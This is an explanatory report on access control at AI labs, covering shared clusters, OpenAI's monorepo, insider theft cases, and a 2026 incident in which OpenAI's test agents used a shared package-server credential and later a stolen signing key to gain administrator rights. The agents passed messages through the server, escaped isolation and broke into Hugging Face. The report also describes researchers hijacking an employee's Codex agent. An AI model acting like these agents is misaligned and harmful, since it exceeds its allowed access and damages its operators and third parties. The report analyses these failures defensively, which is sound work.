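The usual protection is to let one account publish shared libraries and model files and give everyone else read-only access. The publisher can also record a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. Jobs then recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one before loading the file. The publisher must store the hashes where other users cannot edit them, or an attacker could replace them as well. But a researcher who needs a small fix to a library must ask the publisher or keep a private copy, and private copies soon differ from one another.

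A criminal case in Beijing involved write access that a company had failed to remove. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the company moved one department's data from an old cluster to a new one and told the staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one. Everyone acknowledged the message, but the old logins still worked. In September 2024, an engineer from the department used his to start deleting another department's folder, which held its models and training data. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes and ran for more than 17 hours before staff stopped it. In June 2026, an appeal court upheld his sentence of five years and ten months.

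The company had announced a revocation but had not carried it out. The engineer's account could also delete another department's files, which he presumably never needed to do for his work.

### How researchers share access in practice

Everyday sharing is easier to observe on university clusters than on a private company's. *It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 researchers and 10 administrators from 11 universities and one national laboratory. The interviews took place between August 2023 and June 2024 and averaged 52 minutes. Each participant used or ran a system with at least two clusters, hundreds of machines and a petabyte of storage.

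Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes. To test their consistency, they coded four new interviews separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study had 24 participants, nearly all in the United States, so it is better evidence of why people share access than of how often they do.

At these institutions, a professor sponsors each student or outside collaborator, and administrators most often put everyone under the same professor into one Linux group. The system treats an undergraduate who joins for a semester like any other user. Twelve of the 14 researchers said that access within their teams depended on trust and mutual understanding, not formal policy.

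Several researchers had more access than they wanted. One could open other people's folders, including a professor's, and thought it very likely that users could delete each other's data. Another needed only one folder from each simulation but could also access the other 63, and feared deleting them by mistake. This researcher's team had also copied datasets into a directory for a temporary outside collaborator, then discovered that the collaborator could open every other directory in the team's folder. The team had still not found a solution.

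Narrower permissions take time and effort. One researcher had to file a ticket whenever a new person needed access to the lab's part of the cluster. Another, who said that support staff sometimes did not reply for weeks, had once restricted all their folders but later opened them to everyone. Linux access control lists can set permissions for individual users, but an administrator said that support for them on large clusters is limited.

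Team members mostly lose access when they graduate, and some keep it even then. One administrator said, "It's easy to remember to add people to access controls," but one participant's professor sometimes forgot to remove them. Another participant reported that former members could still use the team's resources.

The main obstacle is that administrators, who can change permissions, do not know who has left a project. Professors do know, but at most of these institutions they have to ask an administrator to make the change. Administrators would like professors to take over more of the work but worry that people who rarely use the system will configure it wrongly. Three of the ten administrators described local portals where professors can manage some access themselves. Nath and colleagues recommend giving each permission a start and an end tied to a project or task, so that it lapses unless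 someone renews it.

Only 5 of the 14 researchers were dissatisfied with their clusters overall. Informal trust may work well enough for a team of six with no sensitive data, but it is harder to justify in a company where hundreds of people share storage that also holds unreleased model weights.

### Keeping users apart

Some centres separate users by default instead of relying on them to set permissions correctly. The supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, separates users' files, running programs, network connections and GPUs. Each kind of separation interrupts something researchers commonly do.

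| Separation | How it works | Habit it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The system removes permissions for "everyone else", so 777 becomes 770 | Opening a directory so that any colleague can read a checkpoint |
| Programs | Users see only their own programs and jobs | Checking who is using the GPUs |
| Machines | Each machine runs one user's jobs at a time, and only that user can log in to it | Logging in to a colleague's machine to help fix a run |
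| Network | A program accepts connections only from its owner or an approved group | Opening a colleague's notebook or training dashboard |

Separating files has the greatest effect on sharing, because researchers must then share through a group that an administrator has approved. Most people will probably accept waiting an hour for approval, but if it takes weeks, they may share a password instead, which would defeat the purpose. A centre that introduces this rule therefore needs a quick way to create groups and add members.

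Giving each user a whole machine can waste expensive hardware. If a researcher runs a small test on one GPU of an eight-GPU machine, the other seven stay idle unless the same researcher has more work for them. University administrators often want machines to be shared instead. At many sites, research groups that buy hardware for the common pool get priority on it, and other users can run jobs there when it is idle. One administrator told Nath and colleagues that the centre would not reserve a machine exclusively for its buyers.

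In the 2020 intrusions, user separation would have limited a thief who stole one user's key to that user's files and groups, but only until the thief gained administrator rights. It also offers little protection when many users' jobs share one service credential, as they did with OpenAI's package server in 2026.

If Tian's former colleagues are right, separating machines could have kept him off the machine where the engineer found altered software. It would not have protected the shared storage, since he belonged to the team that used it. To protect it, the team would have had to make the files read-only for most of its members and have someone with write access available whenever one of them needed a change.

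## One code repository open to most staff: OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

Wide access to code was normal at OpenAI, whereas people on shared clusters often gain access because a colleague opens a directory too widely. The company kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone who could open it could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Employees had been objecting to OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

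### What employees warned about

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with top executives and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

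One worry was the single repository, or *monorepo*. Another was research documentation, much of which OpenAI kept on GitHub and Slack. Restricting access to a project's code does little good if its researchers explain the method in a Slack channel that the whole company can read.

Fortune (2024) reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual. Some employees worried that China could steal the technology too.

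The employees' third concern was the internal tools for testing models. Three people told Reuters that researchers' changes to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). A change that lets a tool read one more storage bucket, for example, can widen the effective access of everyone who runs it.

OpenAI disputed the overall picture and answered most of the specific points.

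| Employees' concern | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could read about many unrelated projects | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. The monorepo does not hold all of the code, critical details of the models, or their weights |
| Research documents were widely available | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
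| Testing tools lacked regular security reviews | Internal tools now get regular reviews |
| Management put speed ahead of security | OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states |

The company's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, also called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One of Reuters' five sources confirmed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

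Both accounts could be largely true. The employees described several years, while OpenAI mostly described the present. A company can also keep most of its code in one place and its most sensitive work elsewhere. Radar Digital cautions that the testimony does not establish how serious the weaknesses are now, or that they caused any leak.

The two sides disagree about how much the monorepo would help a rival. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". *Claude帮黑客攻进OpenAI* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, describes code that helps models run faster and more efficiently. Both sides agree that the weights are elsewhere, so a thief could not run OpenAI's models from the repository alone. But a rival that trains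 its own models might benefit longer from an efficiency method than from weights, because it could use the method in every later model.

### Why a single repository resists narrow access

GitHub grants read access only to whole repositories. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, contrasts this with the much finer controls on changes. A developer who wants to change the shared code opens a *pull request*, a proposal that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the main version. The repository's owner can require approval from the team responsible for a directory, and can require the code to pass automated tests. A speech researcher might therefore be free to read all of the language-model training code but need another team's consent to change one line of it.

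The limitation comes partly from Git, the version-control program GitHub runs on. Git normally copies a repository's files and their entire history to each developer's machine. It identifies every version by a hash that depends on all the files and directories in that version, so it treats the project as a single object. Developers can download only some directories to save time and disk space, but they can fetch the rest whenever they like. Git's manual warns that copying may reveal data the owner did not mean to share, and recommends a separate repository for anything private.

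The history also makes it harder to restrict a project later. If a lab moves its unreleased training code out of the monorepo, the old versions stay in the history, where everyone with read access can still find them. The lab can rewrite the history to remove them, but this changes the hash of every later version and forces developers to replace their copies. The lab also cannot recover copies that people have already made.

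In a monorepo, access can grow while the number of entitlements stays the same. Each new project is immediately open to everyone who can already read the repository, just as each new file in Microsoft's storage account was open to anyone with the old link. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people can read a monorepo with 300 projects and that each person needs six of them. That makes 600,000 combinations of person and project, of which only 12,000, or 2%, are necessary. An access review would show only 2,000 entitlements, one per person, and a conscientious manager would confirm almost all of them because almost everyone needs the repository.

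A monorepo can limit who reads sensitive files. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) described a system that Google built for itself. Most of the code was visible to all users, but Google could restrict individual files, such as those with business-critical algorithms, and it logged who read what. A lab that uses ordinary Git would have to build something similar or split its repository.

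Splitting the repository makes shared code harder to change from then on. Suppose 40 projects call the same data-loading function and an engineer needs to change how they call it. In a monorepo, one pull request can update the function and all 40 projects, and the tests can check everything together. If each project has its own repository, the engineer may need 41 pull requests, including some in repositories they are not allowed to see. The old version of the function has to keep working until the last team has switched.

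### From a public forum to the repository

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, reached OpenAI's monorepo from outside the company. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find and report security flaws. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob explain that a flaw in third-party software let them into the server behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. A configuration mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including several employees.

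One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request in the monorepo less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. The pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in one sequence, so developers had probably opened more than a million of the two combined in this repository.

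Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* summarises the Journal's report that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI said its own check found only limited reading of code changes and of descriptive data about private repositories. The researchers say they chose a pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. None of the accounts suggests that they took a significant amount of code, but someone with worse intentions could have kept reading.

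The pull request would have added a line of text to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept it. The rules on changes therefore worked, but GitHub had no comparable rule to stop the employee's account from reading unrelated projects.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500. According to 金融界, it also limited what a forum login could access and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. The forum login only had to identify the visitor, so letting it also open ChatGPT was plainly excessive. The employee's access to the monorepo is harder to judge, because an engineer may well need the repository for daily work, and an agent that writes code needs to read the code around it. Fixing the login closed the route the researchers had used, but anyone who got into the same account another way could still have reached the same code.

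### Agents that work with an employee's access

Codex had access to the monorepo because it worked on the employee's behalf. Once the employee had made that connection, the ChatGPT account effectively had access to the company's code, even though a reviewer looking only at ChatGPT would have seen an ordinary user account. The researchers pointed out that people can also connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email. Someone might do this for a single task and leave the connection in place for months, so that temporary access becomes standing access.

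In Plumb's article, Erik Avakian, formerly the chief information security officer of Pennsylvania's state government, advised companies to start with the credential an agent uses and work out everything that credential gives access to. He recommended giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible permissions. A separate identity lets an administrator see what the agent did and cut it off without locking out the employee.

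GitHub lets a company connect an agent as an app, restrict it to selected repositories, give it read-only access, and issue it tokens that expire after an hour. These limits work well for a company with 200 small repositories, but an agent restricted to a monorepo can still read most of the company's code.

Short-lived tokens would also have done little against Hacktron's method, because someone who controls an employee's account can ask the agent to start another task, and the agent will obtain a new token. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust had found a separate flaw in Codex that exposed short-lived GitHub tokens, and that an automated program could steal and use them before they expired.

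Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers. An intruder might have spent days looking for the valuable parts. Agents have removed this accidental protection because they can search the code much faster, which is also why employees want to connect them to it.

A lab could give agents less access than the people they work for. The program that launches an agent could copy only the directories needed for a task into an isolated workspace, so the agent would never have access to the repository itself. An agent fixing the speech team's data loader would see the loader, its tests and the libraries it used. But some bugs begin in code that nobody expected to matter. To fix one, the agent would have to stop and request another directory, and if engineers approved such requests without thinking, its access would soon grow again.

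### The case for openness

Open code helps researchers most when something breaks. Suppose a training run on 10,000 GPUs stalls because of a fault in another team's library. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, each hour of delay costs $20,000. An engineer who can read the library may find the fault within hours, but waiting a day for permission would add $480,000. Large runs depend on code from many teams, and nobody can predict which part will fail.

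Engineers also can't reuse code they don't know exists. If one team has solved a problem with saving checkpoints, other teams can use its solution, and a researcher who reads another group's training code may notice a technique that would help with a different problem. A manager who decides in advance who needs which project will miss these connections because nobody has made them yet. Openness lets more people catch mistakes, including safety problems that a small team under pressure might overlook.

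These benefits are probably greatest in a company that is growing fast. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in a blog post that the staff had grown from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in a year. Most employees were therefore new, and new employees learn a great deal by reading existing code. He also saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues, which suggests that engineers did not always reuse code they could have found in the monorepo.

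Competition is another reason for keeping access broad. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the race is so tense. Reuters' sources said extra controls could take engineers' time and slow their work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reuters also found that the relative openness of OpenAI and Anthropic helps them recruit and encourages creative work. A lab that restricts access could lose its best researchers, and their knowledge, to a more open rival.

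A company can also use the need for speed to justify almost any delay in fixing security. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about inadequate security months before the company's models attacked outside organisations in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Because there will always be another release, a company that waits for a quiet period to restrict staff access may never do it.

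### The case for compartments

A *compartment* is a body of material that only named people may open, such as the training code for one unreleased model. Its main advantage is that fewer accounts can give the material away. If each account has a probability *p* of falling into an intruder's hands in a given year, and *n* accounts can read a secret, the probability that at least one of them exposes it is

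1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a thousand, the probability is about 86% for 2,000 readers and about 5% for 50. The formula assumes that intruders choose accounts at random and take them one at a time. Hacktron took over several employees' accounts through one weakness, and a determined spy would target the 50 people with access, so the real advantage of restricting access is smaller. It is still likely to be large, because a careless employee whom an intruder finds would usually be outside the compartment.

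Compartments suit research methods particularly well because a lab cannot take back leaked knowledge, just as it cannot take back stolen weights. A rival that has learned how to train a model with half the computing power will keep that advantage. RAND, a US research organisation, has also recommended compartments for research insights.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tents", which limited who could know about its most sensitive algorithms and new products. Employees working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was inside the tent before discussing the model in a shared part of the office. One person told the newspaper that staff at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later began giving them access to particular parts as needed.

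A tent of this kind restricts who can discuss a project, but it protects the project fully only if it also restricts access to the code and documents. Otherwise, an employee excluded from conversations about a model could still read its training code in the monorepo. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, which would solve the problem for that work. It has not said how much sensitive code remains in the monorepo.

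In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve the company's security infrastructure. 张 connects the move to the Hacktron intrusion and the July incident, and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had found and fixed several serious problems. After the July incident, OpenAI announced further controls on access to model weights.

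The reassignment may have been temporary, since EconoTimes describes it as a "sprint" in which engineers looked for weaknesses and fixed them. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another sprint, with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, and promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws. This work makes it harder for an outsider to take over an employee's account, but OpenAI could fix every flaw its engineers found and still leave the same people with access to the same code.

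The argument for openness is strongest for common tools, such as data loaders and test programs, because many teams use them and a rival would learn little from them. It is weakest for a few thousand lines that contain an unreleased training method, and moving only those lines into a restricted repository would preserve most of the benefits of sharing. But they are hard to recognise early enough, since a method often begins as one researcher's small experiment and becomes valuable only after several colleagues have copied it.

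### Two insider cases

An insider already has a working account, so the value of narrower access depends on how much of the stolen material the person needed for the job. The cases of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, make a useful comparison. A jury has convicted Ding. Alfozan faces charges, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

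| | Linwei Ding, Google | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Convicted in January 2026 | Charged in October 2026 |
| Material or place reached | Confidential documents on AI chips, GPU systems and the software that runs them | Allegedly, executives' travel information and a conference room |
| Did the job require it? | Much of it, probably | The travel information, almost certainly not |
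| Likely effect of narrower access | Less to take, mainly on chip design | Less internal information to search, but little effect on the recording device |

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts each of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material to a personal account while secretly involved with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, his job was to develop software that made GPUs run machine-learning work efficiently. Google had authorised him to see confidential information about its hardware, its software platform and the models they supported.

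Ding therefore needed much of the GPU material, and no sensible access restriction would have kept it from him. His need for the documents on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, is less clear. A GPU software engineer might occasionally need to know how the TPUs in the same data centre work, but would rarely need their detailed design. Restricting those documents might have reduced the theft considerably without preventing it. To protect the material he did need, Google had to be able to notice the copying, for example through an alert when one employee uploads hundreds of internal documents to personal storage. It discovered Ding's uploads only at the end of 2023, more than six months after they had stopped.

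Ding's lawyers also used wide access in his defence. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and they argued that Google had left the documents open to thousands of employees. The jury convicted him anyway, but a lab that lets all its staff read everything may find it harder to prove that a particular document was a secret.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan in October 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, where it was found on 30 September. A court filing also states that he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing describes regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

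Engineers have no obvious need to see executives' travel plans, so restricting the plans to the executives, their assistants and the security team would not have slowed anyone's research. Dividing up the code repository would not address the recorder, because it would not keep an employee out of a meeting room. Radar Digital notes that nobody has shown that the practices employees had criticised caused the incident.

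It is unclear from the public accounts how the AI tool found the travel information. Alfozan may already have had permission to open the documents, and the tool only found them for him. Or the tool may have had wider access than he did and passed on what it read. A company can prevent the second case by making the tool check the employee's permissions before it opens a document. That check would not help in the first, because Alfozan would already have been allowed to read the executives' plans.

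## One credential shared by many research jobs: OpenAI's package server, 2026

An employee's account normally belongs to one person, so a company can check what that person opened and close the account without affecting anyone else. Programs, however, often share an account. Until July 2026, many research jobs at OpenAI used the same credential to log in to an internal server. AI agents the company was testing used that credential to gain administrator rights, and within weeks they had broken into other systems at OpenAI and at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

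### What the server was for

Research code relies on *packages*, ready-made software that a program downloads and installs before it runs. OpenAI trained and tested its agents in containers, isolated environments that each held one job. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access, and others only limited access. To let them install packages anyway, the company ran a package server using JFrog's Artifactory software. The server fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the containers.

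A package server spares a lab from giving thousands of containers their own internet connections. But every container can reach the server, and the server can reach the internet, so anyone who takes over the server gets around the limit on the containers' internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), many jobs shared one credential for the server by design.

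### Why labs share service accounts

A shared credential suits containers because they are numerous and short-lived. An engineer puts it in the template from which every container starts, and each new job can install packages immediately. If the credential changes, the engineer edits one setting. Package servers also hold mostly public software, so separate accounts can seem like a lot of work to protect very little.

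Giving every container its own account creates another kind of sprawl. Suppose a lab starts 50,000 containers a day and a clean-up program deletes 99.9% of their accounts when the containers stop. That leaves 50 forgotten accounts a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

A better method is for the system that starts a container to give it a token that identifies the job and expires within the hour, so nobody has to delete the token. However, every service the job uses must be able to check such tokens, and somebody has to run the system that issues them. Tailscale, whose private-network software Hugging Face used, wrote after the incident that a store that issues short-lived credentials on demand takes a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that people skip security measures that require work. OpenAI already had an internal tool for giving employees temporary access, but a container that lasts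 ten minutes can't wait for a manager to approve a request.

### What sharing takes away

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the server could not distinguish between jobs that logged in with the shared credential. If its log showed that the shared account had uploaded a strange file, an investigator would have to work out from other records which container was responsible. That is sometimes possible, and OpenAI's staff did trace suspicious network traffic to a particular test in June. But it is slower than reading a name in a log, and harder once the container no longer exists.

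Sharing also means that an administrator can't cut off one job by revoking its credential. If 3,000 jobs use the credential and one of them misbehaves, revoking it stops all 3,000 from installing packages. Jobs that already have their packages may carry on, but new ones fail at the start. An administrator who isn't sure anything is wrong has a good reason to wait, as with Azure account keys that have each signed many links.

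A job that misuses the shared credential also puts the others at risk. The account must have every permission that any of the jobs needs, so each job gets permissions it doesn't need. Because the jobs install software from the same server, a job that alters the server's contents can affect the rest. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted software image on the server with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the replacement.

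### From a shared credential to administrator rights

The trouble began because OpenAI's agents had permission to write files to the package server, although a job that installs packages only needs to read from it. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. They did not need to exploit a software flaw because the shared credential let them write files and read one another's.

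OpenAI had meant most of these jobs to work in isolation. But the agents had somewhere to leave messages, so they could pass on what they had learned, including credentials, to jobs that started later. The access one job gained therefore lasted after its container stopped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the package server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
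| 26 June | Agents turn the shared credential into administrator rights |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds an unauthorised account, takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI removes the shared credential from new jobs and rebuilds the server |
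| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 13 July | Agents copy the key that signs the server's administrator tokens |
| 19 July | Agents in another test find a copy of the key and become administrators again |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |

The agents relied on several software flaws along the way, including some that nobody had previously known about.

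The agents gained administrator rights on 26 June and created another administrator account 13 minutes later. Such an account has its own login, so it keeps working even if somebody revokes the credential used to create it. To remove an intruder, an administrator therefore has to find every identity the intruder created as well as the one used to get in.

The agents kept these rights for nine days. OpenAI began investigating on 5 July because the server had stopped working, and it might have started later if the agents had sent less traffic.

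### What the first clean-up missed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights with it, and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to the server. Despite these changes, the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

The agents no longer needed the shared credential because the rebuilt server accepted some requests without a login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents creating a new message board this way. On 9 July the server also issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year, but the agents failed to use them to gain administrator rights.

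Anonymous access has the same drawbacks as a shared credential, but in a worse form. Logs don't show who made a request, administrators have no credential to revoke, and all visitors have the same permissions. A lab that removes a shared password but leaves anonymous access in place tidies its records but still doesn't separate its jobs from one another.

### Why revocation fails once the signing key is stolen

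The theft on 13 July was more serious because it gave the agents the means to produce credentials. Servers such as this one give users tokens. A token contains a short text *m* that states who the holder is, what the holder may do and when the permission ends. The server adds a signature *s*, which it calculates from the text with a private key *k*:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

To check a token, the server uses a matching public key *p*:

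Verify(*p*, *m*, *s*) = true or false

If the signature check succeeds and the token has not expired, the server accepts the token's information about its holder. Azure's signed links work on the same principle, except that Azure uses the same secret key to sign and check them.

An administrator can deal with a stolen token by adding it to a list of cancelled tokens or by waiting for it to expire. Cancelling works because the server issued the token and can identify it. But someone who has *k* can forge a token by writing a new text that names an administrator and has any expiry date they choose, then signing it. The server has never seen the forged token, so it can't be on the list. If the administrator finds and cancels it, the thief can sign another within seconds.

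The remedy is to replace *k* and *p*, which also disables every legitimate token, just as replacing an Azure account key breaks every link signed with it. In a planned replacement, the server can accept both the old and new keys for a few days while the company's programs switch over. After a theft, the thief could also use the old key during those days, so the company has to change the key abruptly and break programs that still use the old one.

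Delinea, which sells access controls, says in its analysis *Every credential was a read* (2026) that teams put off replacing signing keys because of that disruption. It recommends keeping the key in a separate service that signs tokens on request. An intruder who took over a program could not take the key, and could request signatures only until the program lost its access.

OpenAI had not noticed the 13 July theft, so it did not know that the key needed replacing. A copy of the key stayed in a part of the package server that anyone could read without logging in. Six days later, agents running a different model found it and used it to sign themselves a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

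Horatau blames the first clean-up for leaving this material where any agent could read it. The dates in OpenAI's technical report do not support that, because the agents stole the key a week after the clean-up. OpenAI's mistakes were leaving part of the server open to anonymous readers and missing the theft. It eventually cut research jobs off from the server and then removed it from the research environment, which avoided the difficulties of repairing trust in it.

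### How far access had spread by 19 July

On 19 July the agents moved from the package server to the machine it ran on, then to a cluster that supported OpenAI's research containers, where they gained full administrator rights. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity system, its secrets store and the automated pipeline that builds and installs software in the research environment.

The agents obtained 956 secrets from the secrets store, including the package server's own master keys and the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. A single program is unlikely to need that many secrets, so the access the agents used was probably much broader than any one task required. OpenAI had recognised this kind of danger in 2024, when it wrote that it restricted its infrastructure pipelines because they could reach secrets.

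The agents used their new credentials to create connections between OpenAI's cloud and the public internet, which may have exposed a limited part of the research environment. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products.

A reviewer examining the shared account in June would have seen a modest permission to use a package server. The account's effective access was already broader, because it let one job influence others through shared files. Software flaws then connected the account to systems that would not have appeared on any list of its entitlements. Standing access determined how much the agents found on those systems.

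The monitoring tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Early on 20 July, they removed the 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had created.

### Exposed tokens and broad accounts at Hugging Face

The agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers to their test, which measured how well they could find and exploit software flaws. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, all with write access to their owners' accounts, and shared them with the others. Ayrey's survey had shown that such leaks are common.

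The agents needed more than ordinary users' tokens to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. They also used flaws in the company's software to run code on 41 of its production servers, and excess permissions let them go much further from there. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is unusually open about the company's own mistakes, and Delinea used it to trace the agents' steps.

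| What the agents obtained | Why it gave them so much access |
|---|---|
| A set of 136 keys stored together | One permission to read the set exposed every key in it |
| A service credential for connecting to clusters | Several clusters accepted the same credential and gave it full administrator rights |
| A reusable key for joining the company's private network | It could add new machines repeatedly, and the agents made 181 enrolments with it |
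| A database password | It had no expiry date, and production servers kept it in their settings |

Hugging Face's service credential is the closest parallel to OpenAI's shared one. It gave the agents control of two clusters within a second of each other, and most of the other clusters were set up the same way. Hugging Face said that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." If each cluster had required its own credential, the agents would have needed to find several, and the company could have revoked one without interrupting the rest.

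Delinea counted twelve main steps by the agents, and in ten of them the agents read a credential from somewhere they could already reach. Delinea sells credential management products, which may explain why it plays down the software flaws. But the facts come from Hugging Face, which had no reason to exaggerate its own errors.

Tailscale, which supplied the private network, also argued that the reusable key was unnecessary. It suggests putting a *proxy*, an intermediary program, between a job and the service it uses. The job sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds one before passing the request on, so an intruder who takes over the job finds no credential to steal. Tailscale sells such a proxy. The proxy would have to be very secure, because every job would depend on it and be able to reach it, as every job at OpenAI could reach the package server.

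Narrow permissions did stop the agents in some places. One agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a Hugging Face server. The agent could read information about that server and the container the credential had come from, but the system refused its requests for secrets and for a wider list of what the cluster was running.

The agents took four private code repositories and some private data. Delinea reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets of test solutions. Reports differ on how the agents used tokens forged with a stolen Hugging Face signing key. Delinea, writing from the company's account in July, stated that the agents had used them only to read their own datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from another user's account.

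Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It did not yet know who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some stolen credentials its investigators had discovered and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

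### What the clean-up cost

OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It could not safely let running jobs continue, as staff did when they closed the ARCHER supercomputer to users in 2020, because the intrusion came from OpenAI's own jobs.

OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then examined the halted jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. For instance, a researcher whose code fetched packages from the old server would have had to find another source before restarting.

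OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Training a coding agent this way requires running a great many containers, so it depends heavily on the systems OpenAI was repairing.

| Work affected | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
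| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold |
| Training and tests of Astra, then unreleased | Some running, but a significant number still paused |
| The research model mainly responsible for the intrusion | All training and use stopped since 25 July |

The intrusion caused only some of these delays. OpenAI also introduced stricter requirements because it had separately found evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It has not said how long the pause would have lasted if it had only needed to replace credentials and rebuild servers.

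The financial cost is also uncertain. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause may have cost a similar amount or far more. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, 10,000 idle GPUs would cost about $6.7 million over two weeks, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many machines stood idle and may have used them for other work. The delay to its models could matter more to OpenAI than the computing bill.

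Some extra work continues after the repairs. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Moving a job into a more isolated environment also takes engineers' time, and OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment research first.

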